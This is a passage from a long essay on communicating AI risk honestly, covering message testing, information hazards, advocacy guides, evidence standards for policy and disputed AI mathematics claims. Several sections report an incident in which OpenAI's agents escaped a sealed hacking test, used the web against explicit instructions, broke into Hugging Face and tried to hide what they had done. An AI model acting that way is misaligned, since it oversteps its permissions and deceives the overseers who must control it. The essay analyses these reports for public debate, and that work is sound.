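In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics",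 but the detailed results place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Something has to come last in a forced ranking. The test doesn't show whether the extinction or jobs messages would move anyone to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One unpopular line, about AI as a good therapist that left its user doubting what was real, lowered the whole mental health score, and unlucky wording could have lowered the extinction score in the same way.

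Newer polling supports part of the diagnosis. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of the full sample put AI among their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since people can still care about their third most important issue, but belief alone evidently doesn't make AI a priority. Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) describes the same gap in the US, Europe and Australia, where large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as extremely important.

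Speakers can lead with concrete harms and still discuss extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions as they listened to a script. The most persuasive order was present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then the Hugging Face break-in, then future catastrophes and specific regulations. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in, and conservatives stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering.

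The firm gives no group sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the break-in may not be the only reason the new script did better. The new script was a better argument in any case, because it offered evidence about the models instead of about what chief executives believe.

Trippenbach and colleagues' recommendation to use vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be" is harder to defend. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the researchers themselves acknowledge that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may make such deaths seem more common than they are. Choosing an example that listeners can relate to is ordinary teaching, but relying on them to misjudge how typical it is comes much closer to deception.

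### What to leave out

Some true information can do harm however carefully it is presented. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classified these hazards partly by how the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard can arise without such details. For example, once the United States had shown that a fission bomb was possible, other countries knew that the effort could succeed before they had worked out how to build one. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, because an attacker with many options gains a lot from learning which ones experts fear most.

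The other three are easier to overlook. A template hazard arises when people copy an example. A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person making it. An evocation hazard arises when vivid presentation triggers a harmful state of mind. Bostrom also sorted hazards by their effects, which include helping enemies, damaging markets and social norms, reinforcing people's biases, causing distress, disrupting computer systems and speeding up dangerous technology. Some people now add that AI models might learn bad behaviour from what people write about AI.

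For anyone speaking about AI, these distinctions mostly justify leaving out methods. An attacker would learn very little from "AI could help someone make a weapon" but could learn a great deal from the steps. A speaker who openly withholds the steps hasn't misled anyone. The concept of information hazards gives much less support to hiding how worried one is. In Bostrom's example of a signalling hazard, able researchers avoid an important subject because it attracts cranks. That example counts against hiding one's worry, and the researchers' motive is close to the embarrassment Soares wants advisers to overcome.

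The concept also applies to campaigns built around a child's death. Bostrom cites several studies that link media coverage of well-known suicides to copycat suicides. Leading with such a case therefore carries a risk that Trippenbach and colleagues don't discuss, and how campaigners tell the story matters as much as whether it is true.

Bostrom is wary of secrecy too. Clumsy suppression draws attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Restrictions on information have also often served insiders, which is relevant when AI companies redact their own reports. Sometimes the danger comes from knowing only part of the story, and the remedy is to say more. Bostrom didn't try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, so his catalogue of them doesn't support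 a general presumption in favour of silence. He suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to truthfulness may itself be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could erode "precious yet fragile norms".

### Two guides for speakers

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, gives practical advice on talking about the dangers of AI in *How to discuss AI Risks*. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, does the same in *Communication Strategy*. Some of their advice helps listeners understand a claim, and some makes them more likely to accept it or act on it. As a rough test, advice that would work equally well for a false claim concerns persuasion.

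| Advice | Center for AI Safety | PauseAI | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Say "human extinction", not "existential risk" | Use simple language and translate it | Clarity |
| Uncertainty | Don't pretend to have all the answers | Don't say that AI will take over, or when AGI will arrive | Clarity |
| Evidence | Point to real incidents and avoid hyperbole | Cite expert surveys and spread no rumours | Both |
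| Starting point | Begin with shared values and the listener's own worries | Acknowledge existing harms | Persuasion |
| Emotion | Tell your own story and don't scare people for its own sake | Show that you are worried and angry | Persuasion |
| Hope | Mention what governments are already doing | Mention past bans, such as the one on CFCs | Persuasion |
| Responsibility | Suggest writing to representatives | Make individuals feel responsible | Persuasion |

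Persuasion isn't a fault in itself. Hope can keep a listener from giving up, and it is honest if the reasons for it are true, but it can't replace an explanation. The Center for AI Safety puts its whole case in two steps: many experts expect AI far smarter than people soon, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control it. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the advertisement made viewers feel bad about extinction, which they already opposed, without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would kill anyone. Another reader thought the campaign seemed fine, since plenty of people already distrusted AI companies.

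The guides' attempts to find common ground can also go too far. The Center for AI Safety suggests that people who worry about unemployment are often worried about losing control over their lives, so the subject leads naturally to humanity losing control to AI. That may sometimes be true, but people who fear losing their jobs are usually worried about practical things like paying the rent.

PauseAI's position is closer to Soares's. It forbids "tactical self-censorship" because, it argues, nobody will be left to tell the truth if every organisation hides how worried it is. Yet some messages it wants members to spread, such as the claim that AI models "are digital brains" or that existing harms "will only get worse", are hard to reconcile with its own advice about uncertainty. Schneider asked for metaphors that convey both urgency and doubt, but "digital brains" conveys only urgency.

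### What a legislator needs to know

If an adviser who mainly fears losing control of AI tells a legislator only about criminals misusing it, the legislator may sensibly draft a law that makes companies check who their customers are and block dangerous requests. That law does nothing about a model that causes harm from inside the company's own computers before any customer has used it. Although everything the adviser said was true, the law addresses the wrong problem. Some people in AI safety think advocates' attempts to sound normal have already led to poor policies.

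Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many policies guard against several dangers at once. Anger about chatbots' effects on children could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophes. Engagious offers some support, since its participants backed six policies, including mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. When the same policies address both kinds of danger, it matters less which one led people to support them.

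The details of a bill still depend on the reason for it. A test of whether a chatbot harms lonely teenagers is very different from a test of whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators. A legislator who thinks a bill is about children will also trade away the clause on companies' internal models to save the clause on age checks. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about everyday harms could get no further than parental controls.

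Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, worries much less about bad laws. Grace thinks that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, and that involving the public isn't very dangerous. This is a good answer to concerns about clumsy laws that do slow AI down, but it doesn't address laws that leave development alone while convincing politicians they have dealt with the problem.

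Apparent agreement can hide a misunderstanding. A volunteer canvassing in New York in 2026 found voters surprisingly ready to agree that people could lose control of AI. A sceptic replied that most of them probably meant that companies and employers would control it instead of ordinary people. If so, a voter who agreed with the canvasser might then support a law that did nothing about the canvasser's fear. Selective messages can also harm the speaker. Listeners who notice a sales pitch rarely mention it, so the speaker seldom finds out whom it put off, and someone who repeats a secondary worry for long enough may start to believe that it is the main one.

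### A limit on persuasion

A rule against false statements wouldn't stop any of this. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky cites the wizards in Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who may withhold the truth but never say anything false. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply, objects that words mean different things in different contexts, so it can be hard to say whether a statement is literally false. Altman's use of "singularity" is an example.

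Yudkowsky proposed a code under which people lie only when an unusually honest person would, such as to hide a fugitive from the Nazis, and tell anyone who asks when they would lie. He first called it the "Bayesian code of honesty", after the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence. It was meant to ensure that a listener who knew when the speaker would lie would never receive misleading evidence. In a discussion of how to talk about AI risk, someone later used the phrase more broadly to mean that a speaker shouldn't say anything they expect to move the listener away from the truth.

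The rule can be stated exactly for a question with a numerical answer. Let *t* be the speaker's best estimate, *b* the listener's belief before the message, and *a* the belief the speaker expects the listener to hold afterwards. The message satisfies the rule if *a* is at least as close to *t* as *b* is.

Suppose a campaigner who mainly fears losing control of AI tells a worker, "AI may take your job. Ask your representative to require safety tests." The campaigner thinks there is a 2% chance that such tests would save the worker's job. The worker's own estimate rises from 10% before the message to 50% after it. The error has grown from 8 percentage points to 48, so the message fails, although neither sentence is false. The campaigner could repair it by adding, "The tests won't save your job. I want them because I'm afraid AI could escape human control."

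A second message might be, "OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test and broke into another company. OpenAI could still shut them down, but I'm afraid that people won't be able to shut down more capable ones." A listener who thought no AI had ever done such a thing would come away with a more accurate belief and learn the speaker's real concern. Mentioning the shutdown is important because a speaker can foresee that some people will imagine a takeover already under way. When Engagious told its groups about the break-in, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Without the mention of the shutdown, the message would be more frightening and might mislead those listeners.

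Large audiences complicate the rule because their members start from different beliefs. Suppose a speaker puts the risk of extinction at 10%, while half the audience puts it at 0% and the other half at 30%. A frightening speech that raises everyone's estimate by 8 points moves the first half closer to the speaker's view, at 8%, and the second half further away, at 38%. The average distance from the speaker's estimate stays at 15 points. If the speaker instead says "about 10%" and explains why, both halves have a reason to move towards that figure. Most speakers are guessing how real audiences will respond, and experiments are needed to find out.

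The rule also measures every message against what the speaker believes. If the speaker's estimate of 10% should have been 1% or 50%, a message can satisfy the rule and still mislead the whole audience.

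## The case for claiming no more than the evidence shows

A speaker can report a personal estimate carefully and still be wrong. People who take the third position want public claims about AI to rest on evidence that others can examine, especially when the stakes are high. An audience that catches someone exaggerating about superintelligence may ignore the next warning, even if it is sound.

Experts tried to answer singularity claims in this spirit as early as 2009. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, had set up a panel on long-term AI futures under its president, Eric Horvitz. The panel's members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen. They asked for more research on keeping complex systems predictable, and suggested explaining to the public why AI scientists felt comfortable. That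 was a reasonable view of the machines of 2009. But calling an outcome unlikely is also a forecast, and scientists who feel comfortable can be mistaken, so sceptics must also avoid claiming more than the evidence shows.

### Five rules and one claim

During the Covid-19 pandemic, *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) advised experts on how to speak in public. As the mathematics magazine *Plus* explains, speakers can't expect an audience to trust them, but they can be trustworthy.

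People often support the claim that AI will be superintelligent by 2030 with a graph of the software tasks that AI can finish, measured by how long each would take a skilled person. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said the length of these tasks was doubling about every seven months. In November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Over a year, task length grows about 3.3-fold at the older rate and about 10-fold at the newer one. The five rules apply to the claim about 2030 as follows.

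1. Inform, don't persuade. Someone who wants to persuade shows the steepest line and stops there. Someone who wants to inform explains that the line is about well-specified, largely software tasks, and that "27 hours", METR's highest figure for public models, is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

2. Give a balanced account, but not a falsely balanced one. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Even in the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, which falls short of being far better than the best of them. A fair speaker would mention slower scenarios too, but needn't give them equal time. In the stalled scenario, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, and in software it had already gone further by late 2026.

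3. Disclose uncertainty. Most evidence that AI's newer reasoning methods work comes from mathematics and programming, and nobody knows how well the skill will carry over to other fields. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among generalists with excellent records. Some speakers fear that such admissions cost them trust, a fear that van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested in five experiments.

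4. State the quality of the evidence. The trend up to now is a measurement. Its continuation to 2030 is an extrapolation, and the step from there to superintelligence is a theoretical argument much like Good's. A speaker who states all of this in the same confident tone makes the argument sound as solid as the measurement.

5. Warn people about misinformation before they meet it. Many will hear "27 hours" and imagine a machine that can do anything a person could do in that time. It is easier to prevent this mistake than to correct it.

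A speaker who followed these rules might say: "AI is improving very fast at well-defined software tasks. If that continues and carries over to other work, AI could match people at most computer-based jobs by 2030. Whether it would then become superintelligent is a matter of argument, and informed people disagree." Saying this takes about twenty seconds, so it fits even in the short interviews Schneider complains about.

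### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known account of AI that tries to stay within the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already learned to distrust impressive results. Kapoor told the Carnegie Endowment that they had found major flaws in research on predicting civil wars. AI tests can have a similar flaw. Developers may train a model on questions later used to test it, and the model then scores well because it has memorized the answers.

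"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. Their view is therefore compatible with transformative AI, but not with a singularity any time soon.

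The prediction is based on how technologies have spread in the past. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People then start using the products, and they and their institutions reorganise around them only later. A research breakthrough speeds up the first stage but may not speed up the last one much, which is why Kapoor expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

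They developed this point in February 2026, when they and several co-authors proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Two agents that each complete 80 of 100 tasks are equally accurate. But if one always fails the same 20, a company can learn not to give it those tasks, while an agent that fails a different 20 each time could fail at any of them. A guide in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, answers common misreadings of their view and compares it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

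The evidence on AI's diffusion is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% at the end of 2024, and that Americans have adopted it faster than they did the internet. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but several others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this pattern if people adopt a tool quickly and organisations change slowly.

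The gap between a clever model and a useful one is closing faster than their account suggests. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3%. Sceptics need to date their evidence too. A much-quoted study found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was speeding them up. The study is still a good warning against trusting users' impressions, but it tested tools from early 2025, so anyone who cites it as a fact about today's AI claims more than it shows.

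*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. A better objection uses the essay's own distinction between description, prediction and prescription. Researchers can test the description now, but they can't yet test the prediction, and the prescription depends on both. Someone who states "AI is normal technology" as a single fact is therefore presenting a forecast with confidence justified only for the description. The forecast also assumes that the past is a good guide, but AI, unlike electricity, may help design its own successors.

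### How scientific panels report disagreement

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They describe the quality of the evidence in words, rather than using the fixed scale from "high" to "very low" certainty that health researchers often use. They call the evidence "uneven", with solid data on some present harms, such as cyberattacks, but mostly laboratory studies, modelling and theory on dangers from future systems. They put an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company or written mostly by employees of one, and they list the gaps in the evidence on each risk.

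Their treatment of loss of control shows how this works for the most disputed risk. They define it as AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find this implausible and others think it could end in human extinction. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy it. This is more useful than just saying that experts disagree, because it tells readers what to look for. But "some" and "others" could mean an even split or one dissenter in fifty. The AI Impacts survey is at least clear about that, with its typical estimate of 5%.

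Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They disagree about how much evidence governments need before acting, but they could all contribute to one account of the evidence, probably in part because the report makes no policy recommendations.

A careful statement can go out of date quickly. The report covers research published before December 2025. In February it was fair to write that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, anyone still quoting that passage was understating what AI could do, although the incident fell short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, knew about this problem and had explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were updating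 the previous edition early.

In July a 40-member scientific panel published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The members warn that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are adding up. Yoshua Bengio chairs one of these efforts and co-chairs the other, and several other people worked on both. Agreement between the two efforts is therefore weaker support than agreement between two separate groups.

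### When a demand for evidence becomes an excuse

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and one that waits for proof may get it too late. For example, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill SB 1047, he wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. The lack of evidence became a reason to reject a bill that would have produced some by requiring companies to file safety reports.

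Bommasani, Narayanan and fifteen others wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it alone will keep overlooking the same kinds of risk.

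Some bias comes from what companies choose to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it, which other developers could have learned from. Some comes from what is easy to measure. Researchers can easily count openly hateful sentences, but they have a harder time detecting that a model subtly associates some groups with worse jobs. Financial ties are another source. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them.

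Dangers that haven't happened before are the hardest to find evidence for. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Those nine flights showed little about its safety, because a shuttle that failed 28% of the time would have about a 5% chance of surviving all nine. Engineers would need about 300 successful flights in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. A few years of AI without a catastrophe is likewise weak evidence that more capable AI will be safe.

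Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They print three quotations, about smoking, climate change and AI, and ask readers to guess which is which. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but an honest scientist and a lobbyist can say the same sentence. By 1965, however, there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry disputed it. There is no comparable evidence for human extinction by AI. The comparison fits better when a company has measured a harm and withheld the results.

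They also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't list. Readers should have been told this, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues' proposal is more persuasive than their comparison. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how developers do it. A ban on a food ingredient is the first kind, and a nutrition label is the second. They grant that poor evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels produce information. They list fifteen measures of the second kind for AI, such as registering powerful models with the government, letting outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

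The seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticised have since moved closer to their position. In 2025, they and three others urged governments to speed up the collection of evidence instead of waiting for it. They wanted developers to test models with outside help before release and to tell the public more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for researchers who break a company's terms of service by probing its models for weaknesses in good faith, and they acknowledged the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. They still put more emphasis than Casper and colleagues do on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine.

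Casper and colleagues weaken their case by calling the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. Reporting rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and a neatly completed risk assessment can reassure the public about a model that nobody understands.

### A false alarm and a missed danger

Much of this dispute comes from treating two decisions as one. A government has to decide what to do about a possible danger, and an official has to decide what to say about it. The first decision depends on both how likely the danger is and how much harm each mistake would do.

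Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage. Pausing development would do 200 units of harm but, if the danger is real, would prevent half the catastrophe's damage. If a country pauses and the alarm is false, it loses 200 units. Ignoring a real danger would leave it 300 units worse off than pausing, since a pause would have prevented 500 units of damage and done 200 units of harm. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, a pause does more good than harm on average when 500*p* is greater than 200, which means *p* is above 40%. A lighter rule that does 5 units of harm and prevents a tenth of the catastrophe's damage meets the same test when 100*p* is greater than 5, so *p* only has to be above 5%.

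An official who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should therefore support the lighter rule and oppose the pause. The need for the rule doesn't make it honest for them to announce that AI will cause a catastrophe, because they think it probably won't. They can say that there is a one in ten chance and that this is enough to justify the rule. The lack of proof that AI is dangerous is a poor reason to reject such a light precaution.

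The same numbers can be used to work out how much evidence is worth. If the chance of danger is 10%, a government with no further information wouldn't pause. Suppose inspectors could find out in time whether the danger was real. The government would then pause only if it was, and pausing would leave the country 300 better off. Since there is a 10% chance of this, the inspections are worth 30 on average, even though they prevent no damage themselves. If the results would come too late half the time, the inspections are worth 15. A government that was already certain either way would gain nothing from them. Casper and colleagues are therefore right that ignorance can justify a rule meant to reduce it.

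This kind of calculation becomes unreliable when the possible loss is extreme. If the damage is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the pause is justified at any probability above 0.04%. Nobody can tell a 0.01% chance of extinction from a 0.1% chance, so the answer depends on a guess. In *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of such risks meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". That is a good reason not to base a very expensive policy on one invented number. It is an equally good reason not to treat the probability as zero or call the danger negligible. Inspections and other cheap precautions are easier to defend because they make sense across a much wider range of guesses.

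The example leaves out the credibility a government loses when it raises a false alarm. Including that loss would raise the threshold for acting somewhat.

### Announcements about mathematics

Claims about what AI can already do should be easier to settle. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of any solutions, and GPT-5 had found them in published papers. Weil deleted the post. He could have truthfully announced that GPT-5 had found forgotten papers, which is useful.

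The announcements of autumn 2026 were far more ambitious, and the proofs stand. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company described this work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November OpenAI released a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as about *n* to the power 2.25. Maier discussed the proof in *Matrix Multiplication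 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

Outsiders can check these results because the proofs are also written in Lean or a similar language for writing proofs. Each step has to follow from earlier steps and the axioms of mathematics, and a fairly small program confirms that it does. Anyone with the files can rerun the program without having to trust OpenAI, understand how the model works or know whether a person helped.

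Yet Lean wouldn't have caught the mistake of October 2025. The solutions GPT-5 found could all have been correct, but the claim that nobody had solved the problems before was false. Checking such a claim means searching the literature or asking someone who knows it. This check was easier in 2026 because mathematicians had been watching the Navier–Stokes problem for decades.

Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one readers have in mind. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof includes an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof without one in November, which Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. That is only half of another prize problem, so "AI solves Yang–Mills"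 would be an exaggeration even though the proof is correct.

Who deserves credit for a proof is harder to check than whether the proof is correct. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the Yang–Mills proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work it relied on. Settling such disputes takes drafts, messages and testimony, and a careful announcement would separate them from the question of whether the theorem is true.

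The proofs also show that caution can lead to underestimates. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts saw a 50% chance of AI reaching 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult test. Seven months later, AI had solved a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A speaker who stays within the evidence therefore shouldn't assume that the truth is always less dramatic than the claims. But the proofs come from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check, so they are much weaker evidence about AI's ability to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty.

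### Cures for disease

People who promise benefits from AI should be as careful with their claims as people who warn about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Company leaders often make such promises, and people demand less evidence for them than for predictions of extinction, perhaps because the promises are more welcome.

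There is good evidence that AI is useful in medical research. The United Nations panel reports that DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, that over 3 million researchers use them, and that this has sped up work on drugs and vaccines. Radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. But knowing a protein's structure is an early step in finding a drug, and a cancer that is detected still has to be treated. Clark's examples of drugs largely designed by AI were still in trials, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients.

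Suppose it takes four years to find a promising drug and seven to test it in people. If AI halves the time it takes to find one, the total falls from eleven years to nine, or by about 18%. Even if finding the drug took no time, the seven years of testing would remain. AI might also shorten trials or help researchers choose drugs that are more likely to work, but each of these is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Adoption after approval takes time too. Bengio and colleagues report that diagnostic systems which match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

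A stronger claim would need results from patients. To show that an AI-designed drug works, researchers give it to a randomly chosen group of patients, give the others a placebo or the usual treatment, and compare how the two groups do. To show that AI is speeding up medical progress, they would also have to compare how many drugs succeed, and how quickly, with and without it. A computer can't check these claims overnight as it can a proof, but outsiders can at least examine the trial results.

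Promises of cures also affect the argument about slowing AI down. If AI really would cure major diseases within ten years, a two-year pause could lead to millions of preventable deaths, which should be weighed alongside the damage from a catastrophe. But any such figure combines a guess about when the cures will arrive with a guess about how much of the work depends on more powerful models. Listeners need to hear both guesses and the reasons for them, just as they need to hear the reasons for Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

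## The case that talk of superintelligence is itself the distortion

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball uses the exchange to show how weakly journalists question such claims. He argues that AI companies have been setting the terms of the debate for years, and that most people assume the builders of a technology know best what it will do.

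Ball would rather challenge "the framing" than ask Hinton where the 10% came from, as someone who wanted better evidence would have done. In Ball's view, anyone who argues over the number has already accepted that extinction by AI is the thing to talk about.

### "Rogue models" and the companies that run them

In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, trace the problem to particular words. They complain that the press spent the summer repeating companies' humanlike descriptions of their software. Like Riemer and Peter, they object that calling a program a "rogue model" shifts the blame to the program, and they add that the phrase advertises the product as powerful enough to go rogue.

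Two descriptions of the Hugging Face break-in show the effect. "A rogue model escaped and hacked another company" leaves readers with nothing to ask OpenAI. "OpenAI failed to seal off a test of its agents' hacking skills, and the agents broke into another company" makes readers wonder who approved the test and who checked that it was sealed off. An editor can choose the second wording without deciding how intelligent the agents were.

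A regulator needs to know what the software did as well as what the company did, so describing the incident only as a security lapse at OpenAI would leave out too much. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, communicated with one another, used the web despite explicit instructions not to, and tried to hide what they had done.

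### Warnings as advertisements

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. Many people on the left now use the word for warnings from inside the AI companies. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a machine able to kill everyone is also worth a huge share of society's resources. The danger even becomes a reason to keep building, so that conscientious people get there before reckless ones.

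In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make an academic version of this case. They start with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn the group they hold responsible, experts offer remedies, and the authorities impose controls that outlast the scare. Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm about AI follows this pattern, except that it comes mainly from AI companies' leaders and investors, and its target is an imaginary, superhuman version of a commercial product instead of a group of people. Protesters can accidentally help the companies. When someone writes "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of an AI institute in Montréal, it isn't clear which technology they oppose, and treating "AI" as one powerful enemy supports the image of it that the companies promote.

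Calling talk of superintelligence a moral panic or criti-hype doesn't show that the danger is small. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms", so one has to measure the harm before calling the reaction a panic. Criti-hype likewise requires an inflated claim. If a dam is cracked, an engineer who says so isn't spreading criti-hype, even if he sells concrete.

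The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain a detail in Gebru and Bender's article. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic and Meta admitted to similar incidents. Gebru and Bender describe Anthropic as proud of its disclosure and Meta as reluctant. If escapes were reliably good for business, Meta would probably have been proud of its disclosure too.

### Claiming much and retreating to little

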